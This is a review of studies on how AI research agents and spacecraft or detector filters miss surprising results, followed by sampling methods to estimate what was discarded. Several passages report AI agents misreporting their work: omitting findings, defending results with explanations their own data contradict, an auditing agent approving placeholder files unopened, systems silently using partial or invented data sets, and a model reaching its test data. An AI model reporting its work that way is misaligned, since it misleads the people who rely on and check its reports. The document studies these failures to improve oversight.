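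### Fake results and reruns

Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, tested the opposite error of accepting a false result. The test turns a published neuroscience paper into a game. The agent proposes a topic and designs a study, and the software replies with a study from the paper and its result. The agent then chooses whether to repeat the study, move to another topic or draw a conclusion. At a chosen rate, the software replaces the real result with a plausible fake that contradicts the paper. Cui counted a fake as spotted if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study.

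The agents ran on o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all released in 2025. As the share of fake results rose, the agents generally asked for more reruns, but they still accepted many of them. Cui also showed the fake results to the models outside the game and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models got about half right. In the game, the share they spotted could be lower, which Cui attributes to the effort of keeping track of a long investigation.

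The comparison with 50% is less damaging than it looks. Outside the game, the models judged only fakes, so the test did not measure how often they would also have called true results invalid. Inside the game, they reran true results far less often than fake ones. Suppose 20 of 100 results are fake, and an agent reruns 30% of the fakes and 2% of the true results. About six of its eight reruns are for fakes. An agent that flipped a coin would rerun ten fakes but also 40 true results. The first agent uses a much larger share of its reruns on fakes, but it spots fewer of them and lets 14 into its conclusions.

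The test measures doubt only by reruns, so it would record a miss if an agent distrusted a result and discounted it later without asking for the study again. The agents may also have recognized some fakes from memory, because they had probably read many of the papers in training. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse in the game on papers published after their training data ended.

This makes the test hard to apply to real surprises. Agents had instructions to repeat any study whose outcome differed from their expectations, which would include true discoveries. Repeating a surprising study is good practice, because a real effect should appear again. The danger is that an agent will repeat the study until it gets the result it expected and then report only that result. InquiTree did not test whether agents did this.

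### Data that contradict what the model already knows

A language model brings expectations from its training, which may include the textbook answer to the question. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured how much this matters. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells, and made several versions of the data behind each one:

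- In the unchanged-evidence version, they shuffled cells and renamed identifiers without affecting the answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- In the reversed version, they made the data support a different answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another cell type.

The researchers checked every edit to the data with a statistic chosen in advance, so they knew how an agent that relied on the data should respond. They also ran the agents with no data. When the evidence was unchanged, the agents' answers stayed the same in 98% of comparisons, as often as when the researchers repeated a run. Changes in the agents' answers to the other versions were therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

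| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the same agent also followed the evidence when it was reversed and, when it was withdrawn, either changed its answer or stated that the data could not support one. The Claude models averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but 41% on this measure. Haiku, which had the lowest ordinary accuracy, scored highest on this measure, partly because it often changed its answer after a withdrawal without stating that evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li required such a statement, every agent's score fell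 to between 17% and 28%.

In 35% of the runs with data withdrawn, the Claude agents stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of these cases, or about 29% of all the runs with data withdrawn, they gave the original answer anyway. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and then chose PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". This happened partly because the format required the agents to pick an option. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit they earned for the unsupported answer, without making them less accurate on intact data.

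Reversed evidence is closer to a real surprise, because the data support an answer other than the expected one. The Claude agents followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping the original answer could be reasonable. If an agent is 99% sure of a biological fact and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the fact is wrong, the fact is still 83% likely (the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 20). But a careful scientist would mention the conflict, and in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never did. The questions also asked what the supplied data showed, so the agents had less reason to rely on general knowledge.

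Some trace of the conflict did survive, because each agent also had to state whether the data supported its answer. Agents claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed evidence. These statements worked much like flags on doubtful readings, but a reader who saw only the final answers would miss them.

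Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions that depended on them. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and the GPT models changed in the same direction. The agents could therefore analyze the reversed data. Their knowledge of the genes had probably kept them from using the result, though hiding the names may also have removed other clues.

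This suggests having such agents analyze the data with the names hidden and then again with them visible. If the answers differ, a person should check the analysis. The method works only where the labels can be separated from the evidence. An astronomer could hide a star's catalog number, but the agent may still recognize the spectrum by its shape.

Agents that check other agents can add to the problem. Zhang and Li asked language models to grade the runs and gave them the original answer key, as a benchmark would. Almost nine times out of ten, the graders scored a run that followed the reversed evidence lower than one that ignored it. They did better when told to judge whether the answer followed from the data. A laboratory that used graders with the ordinary instructions to choose which reports people read could filter out the surprising ones a second time.

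Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, found that AI models could read plots fairly accurately but had trouble when a plot contradicted their prior knowledge. In its tests, Posit secretly altered the data in 11 examples. In one, it reversed the horsepower values in a well-known data set about cars, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Posit also tried having a second model describe the plot, with instructions to ignore prior knowledge. The description was accurate, but the main model still mostly disregarded it when it conflicted with the main model's own reading.

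### Explanations that the data contradict

An agent can also report a result correctly and attach an explanation that hides what was unexpected about it. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this with a simulated particle detector buried in ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of light at the detector could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp burst of early light. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light is spread over about ten nanoseconds. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive soon after the first:

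f(W) = (photons arriving within time W of the first) / (all photons in the event)

This share is higher for muons when W is set to about one nanosecond. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 in 20 trials under four sets of instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one trial each per set. All three models are well behind the strongest of late 2026. Eulig then counted the trials in which an agent got a result that held up but defended it with an explanation its own data contradicted.

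| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five required steps, including a challenge to the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background supplied | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

Most trials did not fail in this way. The study shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is, because there were so few trials and Eulig alone classified the outcomes.

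The three failures on the open question had the same cause. The agents calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration rather than in a fixed time window. If an event's last photon arrives at 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 5 nanoseconds. A single late photon at 100 nanoseconds extends that quarter to 25 nanoseconds, which may include nearly all the other photons. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they had more late photons. At a distance of 10 meters, the agents' measure was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons.

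The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. Eulig applied a fixed one-nanosecond window to the same events and got the opposite order, with 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. The agents' raw data contained the contradiction, but they missed it because none of the three had calculated the number that would reveal it, not because they saw a contrary number and dismissed it.

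Another agent claimed that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the arrival times over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table contradicted this, listing a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 meters, barely above the 6.52 for electrons.

One of the Gemini trials is a clearer example of explaining a result away. The agent had claimed that muons produce a wider spread of arrival times, but its data at 25 meters showed the reverse. It reported the reversal, attributed it to "increased photon scattering", and still called the measure robust. When Eulig combined many runs, muons had the wider spread at that distance, so the reversal was probably a chance fluctuation. The agent was right to give the reversal little weight, but it had no evidence for the cause it gave. Because it had reported the numbers, a reader could spot the problem.

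The trials with false background information gave the most encouraging result. The instructions stated, wrongly, that electrons should have the larger share of early photons. All five Claude agents calculated the share, found the opposite and explicitly rejected the claim. Both Gemini agents rejected it too. So language models can follow evidence that contradicts what they have been told. This was easier than in Zhang and Li's experiment because the task asked the agents to calculate the quantity that the false claim was about. Language models may also reject a claim in their instructions more readily than a fact they learned in training.

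Agents that rejected that claim could still make other errors. The Claude agent whose table included the 6.73 nanoseconds was one of the five that had just rejected the false background. A test of whether an agent gives up a planted belief can therefore overstate how carefully it treats its own explanations.

### Findings left out of the report

The wording of a request for a summary influences what the summary leaves out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave each case to four models with three different instructions. One asked for all significant findings, another for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the third for the nodule alone, with nothing else mentioned.

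| Model | Reported the second finding when asked for everything | When asked for a nodule work-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% |

No model reported the second finding when told to mention nothing else. That result is not very informative, because the models were following an explicit instruction. The request for a nodule work-up is more realistic because it did not forbid mentioning other findings, and a person making that request would almost certainly want to hear about a collapsed lung.

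Shin counted an omission only if the same model had reported the finding in the same case when asked for everything, so an inability to report the finding cannot explain the gap. It is less clear whether the models noticed the finding when they left it out, because the text was in their context but their answers do not show how they processed it.

Shin also placed a star or a faint disc on chest images. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never reported either object when asked to count pairs of ribs, but usually reported them when asked to describe everything. Here the models may not have detected the objects while counting. People make similar mistakes. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan.

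Across all seven models Shin tested, the gap ranged from minimal to complete, and it did not shrink steadily with model size. One leading model reliably reported the dangerous findings despite the narrow request. The four models in the table are all well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their percentages may not apply to current assistants.

Such omissions can be corrected as long as the source survives. In 24 cases, Shin had a separate model review the material with an open-ended instruction, and it restored every missing finding. But these were short texts with one dangerous item each. In a project with thousands of results, a reviewer would have to decide which of many oddities to include in the summary, and could make the same kind of omission.

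Research tasks provide similar evidence. The data files in Eulig's simulation labeled the origin of every photon, and 20–30% of the photons in muon events came from secondary electrons knocked loose along the track. These photons affect the arrival times, yet 16 of the 20 Claude reports did not mention them. Some of those 16 reports may still have reached sound conclusions, but their readers could not tell that the agent had left out part of the physics.

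Huang and colleagues measured a partial form of omission, in which an agent identifies a problem but does not limit its conclusions accordingly. Their agents fully recognized the problem in 425 of the analyses that contained one. In 126 of these, or 30%, the agents earned only half credit on whether their conclusions reflected the limits of the evidence. The share ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Better detection would not have helped in these cases, because the agents had already noticed the problem.

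### Agon and "anomaly blindness"

Sun and colleagues, who developed Agon, make the strongest claim about failures to notice. They report that a robot-control program never touched its target object in 1,280 simulated attempts, although every attempt was reported as completing normally. Agon's agents did not notice the problem. Sun and colleagues call this anomaly blindness and write that current language models fail such tests "systematically". They class it among the failures that no agent in the system can detect.

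This short case report does not establish whether any agent examined the measurements that would have revealed the missing contact, or whether the agents read only the line reporting that each attempt had finished. If they read only that line, they were relying on a bad summary. Agon can also assign different models to different roles, and the developers do not link this failure to a particular model.

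Language models do miss anomalies, but the experiments do not show that they do so in general. Whether they do depends on the data they examine, the task and their prior knowledge. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 found and rejected a false statement about their data, the agents in InquiTree reran fake results more often than true ones, and those in *DISCERN* recognized hundreds of planted problems. On sound data, the agents in *DISCERN* saw problems that were not there.

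An appendix that Agon wrote about itself contains a counterexample. In the robotics project, more than 30 results files contained only placeholder values. An auditing agent checked that the folders existed and counted the files, but approved the work without opening them. Other agents then drafted a paper, and people discovered the problem the next morning. They later gave the same files to a single language model and told it only to take over the project and decide the next step. It opened the results files and found the error at once.

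The appendix attributes the failure to the division of labor, with each agent assuming that another had checked the numbers. That would make it a gap in responsibility rather than an inability to recognize a bad result. This is only one incident, though, and a system's account of its own failures deserves some caution.

Another incident shows that an anomaly in the files is not always a discovery. The developers write that Agon accepted videos in which objects floated and robot grippers closed on empty air, although a person could see immediately that the robot had failed. According to the appendix, the robot had performed correctly, but the video software had frozen and produced corrupted images. The people involved spent a day believing that the experiment had failed. The agents were still wrong to pass over the videos, since someone needed to find out why the images did not match the success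 rates. But it would also have been a mistake to treat the images as evidence about the robot.

Agon also lost valid results without deleting them. Agents completed some evaluations but never added the results to the project's main table. The agent that planned the next experiments read the table and not the disk, so it concluded that nobody had run those evaluations, and their results went unused for the rest of the project.

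Better records make such losses easier to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and code version, and lets separate auditing agents search these records. When the researchers inserted errors into the system's claims, an auditing agent detected them with an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. In a test with people, the share of reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high when participants had an auditing agent's help as when they had only the paper and code. This is good evidence that saved records help people catch false statements. An omitted result is harder to catch this way because the report contains no statement to check against the records.

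## Measuring what a filter has discarded

To count the results an agent left out of its report, someone has to examine the omitted material. There is usually far too much to read, as there is in a spacecraft's memory, but a random sample can give an estimate.

### Estimating the miss rate

The software has to draw the sample before the filter acts. Suppose a spacecraft makes a million observations and sends a random 1% of them, or 10,000, in addition to whatever the filter selects. It also records whether the filter kept or rejected each sampled observation. Scientists examine the sample without seeing those records and find 40 observations they would have wanted. If the filter had rejected 10 of the 40, its estimated miss rate is 25%. Each sampled observation stands for 100, so the filter probably rejected about 1,000 such observations. These estimates are rough because they are based on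 only 40 cases, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from 13% to 41%.

Teams sometimes check only the discards, which measures the share of discards that are losses (observations scientists would have wanted) but not the share of surprising observations that the filter missed. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen discards and find no losses. If 1% of all discards were losses, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the loss rate could therefore still be about 1%, which is 10,000 losses in a million discards. A filter that lost 10,000 surprising observations and kept 100 would have missed 99% of them, yet it could still pass this check. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one discard in 10,000 is a loss, a team would have to check about 30,000 discards and find no losses.

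Particle physicists measure a trigger's misses by comparing it with a second, "reference" trigger. Lendermann, Haller and colleagues (2009), in *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis*, define a trigger's efficiency as

ε = (collisions selected by both triggers) / (collisions selected by the reference trigger)

To measure how often a trigger misses the collisions they want to study, physicists test it on collisions of that kind recorded by a reference trigger. If the tested trigger accepts a fraction ε of them, its miss rate is 1 − ε. The reference trigger has to use independent information. For example, physicists could test a calorimeter trigger on collisions that a muon trigger recorded. If both triggers used the calorimeter, they would tend to miss the same collisions, and the efficiency ε would look too high. A random trigger avoids this problem but records very few collisions of any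 rare kind.

### Correcting the picture of the whole

Selected data are also an unrepresentative sample of what the instrument measured. Suppose a rover photographs 10,000 rocks, 100 of which are bright. Its software sends all 100 pictures of bright rocks and a random 2% of the others, which is 198 pictures. Bright rocks then make up 34% of the pictures that reach Earth but only 1% of the rocks the rover photographed.

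Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each selected rock as 1/p rocks, where p is the probability that it was selected. Each bright rock counts once and each of the others counts 50 times, which gives the correct totals of 100 bright rocks and 9,900 others.

Lendermann and colleagues use the same method for collisions. When a trigger accepts too many collisions to record, the experiment keeps only one in d of them. A collision's chance of being recorded is then ε/d, so its weight is

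w = d/ε

Large weights make estimates noisy, because the uncertainty of a total is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the 198 ordinary rocks this is about 700, so the estimate is 9,900 ± 700. If one of the 198 were strange, it would represent 50 strange rocks, with an uncertainty of 50.

Weighting each selected observation by one over its chance of selection can't correct for observations that had no chance, because 1/0 is undefined. Most novelty filters rank observations by score and send those at the top, so everything below the cutoff has no chance of selection. Also sending a small random sample of all observations gives each one a known, nonzero chance.

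### What a random sample can catch

A 1% random sample contains at least one of k surprising observations with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ. The table also gives this probability for smaller and larger samples.

| Surprising observations | 0.1% sample | 1% sample | 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the software chooses each observation separately. If it samples whole minutes of data, and all 500 surprising observations fall in the same minute, a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including them. Even if the sample includes them, someone still has to recognize that they are surprising.

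Random samples help preserve evidence of common surprises, which novelty scores can misclassify as background. Almost any random selection of images of Bennu, for example, would have shown its rocky ground. A 1% sample would almost always leave out a single hot spot on Europa, but novelty scores help preserve rare, conspicuous surprises of this kind.

Both methods miss surprises that are rare and inconspicuous. They would probably miss a single small patch of ulexite in Europa's ice. Enlarging the random sample helps little, since even a 10% sample would miss a single observation nine times out of ten. Other safeguards might still catch the patch, by measuring it in a way that makes it stand out or by giving people more time to notice it.

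### Summaries of everything

The clearest measurement of what an onboard filter missed comes from BATSE, an instrument on NASA's Compton Gamma Ray Observatory. BATSE detected gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant explosions. Its computer recorded a burst in detail only when the count rate passed a threshold. The satellite also sent a nearly continuous record with a resolution of about one second, which astronomers could search later.

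*The Intensity Distribution of Faint Gamma-ray Bursts Detected with BATSE* reports a search of six years of this record. The search found 2,265 bursts, including 873 (39%) that the onboard trigger had missed.

Most of these were probably fainter examples of a known phenomenon. Kommers, Lewin and colleagues had earlier found 91 missed bursts in 345 days of data, as reported in *A Search for Non-triggered Gamma Ray Bursts in the BATSE Data Base*. They concluded that the trigger's biases had not significantly affected the completeness of the published catalogs. But they also found that the trigger had missed 110 low-energy events of unknown origin.

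Besides missing faint bursts, the computer could miss a burst that raised its estimate of the background and so appeared too weak to record, according to *A Non-Triggered Burst Supplement to the BATSE Gamma-Ray Burst Catalogs*. The RX score has the same weakness when a new material fills much of a scene.

The six-year search of the summary also missed 423 bursts that the onboard trigger had caught, because they fell in gaps in the record or lasted much less than a second. In *Search for Non-Triggered Gamma Ray Bursts in the BATSE Continuous Records*, another team tested its own search by adding about 6,800 artificial bursts to the record, and found about 3,780 of them. Most of the artificial bursts were deliberately faint, so the search would have found a larger share of bright ones.

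### Delayed deletion

A summary may be too coarse to show whether a faint signal is real. Delayed deletion keeps the full data for a while so that people or other instruments can request them.

The burst detector on NASA's Swift satellite records the time, position and energy of every count. The satellite can't send all of these data to Earth, so it holds them in a memory that it continually overwrites. *Gamma-ray Urgent Archiver for Novel Opportunities (GUANO)* (Tohuvavohu, Kennea and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that recovers some of them. When another observatory reports an event, such as a gravitational wave, the system checks whether Swift could have detected it. It then commands the satellite to save up to 200 seconds of data from around the time of the event.

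To save the right data 99% of the time in 2018, the command would have had to arrive within 20 minutes. Ordinary contacts with ground stations were too infrequent for about 80% of the alerts, so the team automated requests for time on NASA's relay satellites. By 2020 the system had recovered data for more than 700 events and was succeeding about 90% of the time. In simulations, having the full data raised Swift's detection rate by more than 400% for bursts like the one that accompanied the 2017 neutron-star merger.

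This is good evidence that delayed deletion works when another instrument triggers an alert. Without an alert, Swift still overwrites the data. Near Europa, no other observatory would be available to send one, and a radio command takes more than half an hour to arrive. Europa Clipper could instead send thumbnails and keep the full data until people chose which data to downlink, much as MMS does. A tenth of its storage would hold about 100 data cubes from the MISE spectrometer. This would leave less room for the next flyby's data, and radiation could damage the cubes in storage.

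### Several selectors with different inputs

Two selectors are more useful if they tend to miss different things. CMS runs two anomaly triggers partly for this reason. MMS also has two selectors. Its onboard software uses ten-second averages of a few measurements, while a neural network on the ground uses 123 features of the low-resolution data. Argall and colleagues found that only 83 of the network's 360 selections overlapped with the onboard software's.

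The scientist on duty had also chosen 81 of those 83, so a rule that kept only what both selectors chose would have produced very few false alarms. But it would also have dropped the network's other 277 selections, 176 of which the scientist had chosen. Keeping whatever either selector chooses is better for catching surprises, although it uses more of the downlink.

The overlap between two selectors also gives an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. BATSE's onboard trigger caught 1,815 bursts during the six years of the later search, which found 2,265, and 1,392 were in both groups. The estimated total is

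1,815 × 2,265 / 1,392 ≈ 2,950

The two methods found 2,688 different bursts between them. If each method's misses were unrelated to the other's, roughly 260 more would have escaped both. Very faint bursts were hard for both methods to detect, so the true number missed could be much higher.

### Alarms on rejection counts

A filter can also report how many observations it rejects for each reason, using only a few bytes per count. If a filter normally rejects about 100 readings a day as implausible, chance alone will change the count by about 10. A jump to 150 would be a clear warning, but a single surprising reading would add only one to the count, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

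The evidence that such alarms work comes mostly from the ozone case, in which a jump in flags alerted NASA's team. No one seems to have systematically tested how often these alarms reveal real surprises.

For some filters, the number of rejected observations doesn't show whether the data have changed. If the software always sends the top 50 of 10,000 observations, it rejects 9,950 whatever they contain. A trigger that adjusts its threshold to hold its rate steady has the same problem. Operators of such systems should instead count how many observations exceed a fixed score, or watch for changes in the threshold.

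### Planted signals during operation

Planted signals can test a filter while it is working, under real noise and with whatever faults the instrument has developed. The largest example comes from CHIME, a radio telescope in Canada that searches for fast radio bursts, flashes from space that last about a millisecond. *An Injection System for the CHIME/FRB Experiment* (2022) describes an early campaign of about 85,000 artificial bursts, which showed that the search was much more likely to miss long bursts and bursts with strong scattering, in which gas along the way has smeared out the signal.

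*Debiasing the Observed Fast Radio Burst Population with the CHIME/FRB Selection Function* (McGregor, Hessels and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger campaign, in which the team planted 587,367 bursts in the live data over five days in September 2025. The software detected 130,763 of them, or 22%. Many of the planted bursts were close to the limit of what the telescope can detect, so this result does not mean that the software misses 78% of real bursts.

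The results show how the chance of detecting a burst depends on its brightness, length and scattering, so astronomers can use these probabilities to weight the real bursts. After this correction, the number of strongly scattered bursts appears to fall slightly as scattering increases, though the data are also consistent with a flat or slightly rising trend.

The team also tried to test unfamiliar kinds of bursts. It drew the lengths and scattering times of 70% of the planted bursts from the range seen in real ones, and spread the other 30% evenly over a much wider range. In the first campaign, only 10% had come from the wider range, which left too few strongly scattered bursts for a good estimate. But every planted burst had a single peak, so the test provides little evidence about more complicated shapes. The test also left out the people who make the final check.

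As a precaution, CHIME's operators switched off several services, including alerts to other astronomers, during the run of planted signals. On a spacecraft, the test would use processor time but little downlink, since the software would need to report only which planted signals it had found. The software would have to label each planted signal, as CHIME does, so that nobody mistakes it for a discovery.

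### Keeping track of what AI research assistants leave out

For an AI research assistant, the closest equivalent of a rejection count is an exclusion log, which lists everything the assistant dropped and why. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of how reliably language models make measurements, includes such a log. One entry covers all 100 responses from a day's run, which were unusable because a setting had never reached the model. The researchers permanently excluded the responses but kept them on file and disclosed the fault. This example shows that keeping an exclusion log is practical, but not that it prevents losses.

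There is better evidence that detailed records help reviewers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out research and write papers about it. Both sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or made up their own data sets, without mentioning this in the paper. They also tended to report the experiments that scored best on the test data. A language model looking for such problems was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

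In tests by Queen and colleagues, scientists who worked with an auditing agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. Auditing agents also found that a model under development had gained access to its test data. Because the system had saved every step, the researchers could return to an earlier version and redo the affected work.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends logging everything, and its method includes asking the agent to write down its work and decisions after each session. If the agent didn't notice something odd, its account will probably leave it out. Automatically saving every step avoids this problem.

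Comparing a report with its records can miss an error that appears in both. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested software that traces each number in a report back to its source. The software caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their records, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. A language model flagged 23 of those 25.

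Dong also tested two checkers on 140 faulty data sets. Fixed rules flagged 92 and a language model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, which is 20 more than the rules alone and close to the 114 expected if their misses were unrelated. Both checkers missed the other 28. The faults were planted errors, so the test doesn't show whether either checker would flag a true but surprising result.

A register of unexplained results would serve that purpose more directly. Each result would stay on the register until someone explained it, so it could not disappear from one summary to the next. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest working example, a robot-navigation project. Before each experiment, the project's agents fill in a card with a prediction and the result that would prove it wrong. They can't change these entries once the experiment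 has run. Afterward, they add the outcome and the next open question.

About three quarters of the agents' hypotheses were false, and the failures stayed on record. The researchers ran the project twice to test a component other than the cards, and used the cards both times, so the results don't show how much the cards helped. An oddity unrelated to the prediction could also go unrecorded.

Other schemes remain proposals. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a record format that includes failed experiments and abandoned approaches. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues for linking every claim to its evidence and to the files that produced it.

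Nobody appears to have tested the simplest safeguard, which is to have people check a random share of what an assistant left out. Current tools tend to direct people's attention by score. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes one such tool and a trial of it on 103 papers written by an automated research system. The tool uses review scores and novelty to suggest which papers people should read, and Pal and Mueller recommend concentrating on borderline papers instead of checking all of them equally. This is a sensible way to find likely problems, but it gives no estimate of what is in the papers nobody reads.

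A random check of an assistant's unreported results has limits too. Suppose an assistant produces 5,000 results and reports 50 of them. If a reviewer reads 300 of the other 4,950 at random and finds nothing important, there could still be nearly 50 important omissions, about as many as the results in the report. The reviewer should also look at some of the raw data, because a log can't contain a plot that the assistant never made. Unlike a spacecraft team, the reviewer can draw a larger sample later if the files still exist.

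### How much to set aside

The main objection to these safeguards is that they use downlink capacity that could go to the science the mission was designed to do. For some missions this is a serious loss. MMS can send only about 4% of its high-resolution data, so a random 1% sample of those data would use a quarter of the downlink.

A mission could begin by deciding how common a surprise must be before it wants to be confident of sampling it. To have a probability c of catching at least one of k surprising observations, it needs to sample a share

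r = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/k)

To have a 95% chance of recovering at least one of the surprising observations a filter has discarded, a mission would have to send back a random 0.6% of all discarded observations if 500 of them are surprising, 3% if 100 are, and 26% if 10 are. Few missions could send back 26%, so most would have to rely on other safeguards for surprises that rare.

The team should then work out what that sample would displace. If the spacecraft sends its highest-ranked data first, the sample displaces only the lowest-ranked data that would otherwise have fit. Scientists can look at examples of the displaced data and decide whether they are worth more than the random sample. Random samples can also help calibrate instruments and train filters, as zero-bias data do at CMS.

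Sampling in small pieces can use less of the data allowance. If MISE has room for eight data cubes per flyby, sending one at random would use an eighth of its allowance. The instrument could instead send 7,680 single-pixel spectra, drawn at random from everything it had recorded, and use only 1%. Scientists would lose the surroundings of each pixel, but they would see a much wider range of places.

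The right share also changes over time. It should be largest at the start, as on Europa Clipper's first flyby, when nobody knows what ordinary data look like. It should not fall to zero later, because instruments age and conditions change.

The mission team should also agree before launch on what would make it raise the share again. In a 1% sample, one confirmed miss suggests about 100 in total, so even one is a good reason to look harder. Without an agreed rule, the team is likely to cut the random sample first when downlink runs short, because most of what it returns is dull.
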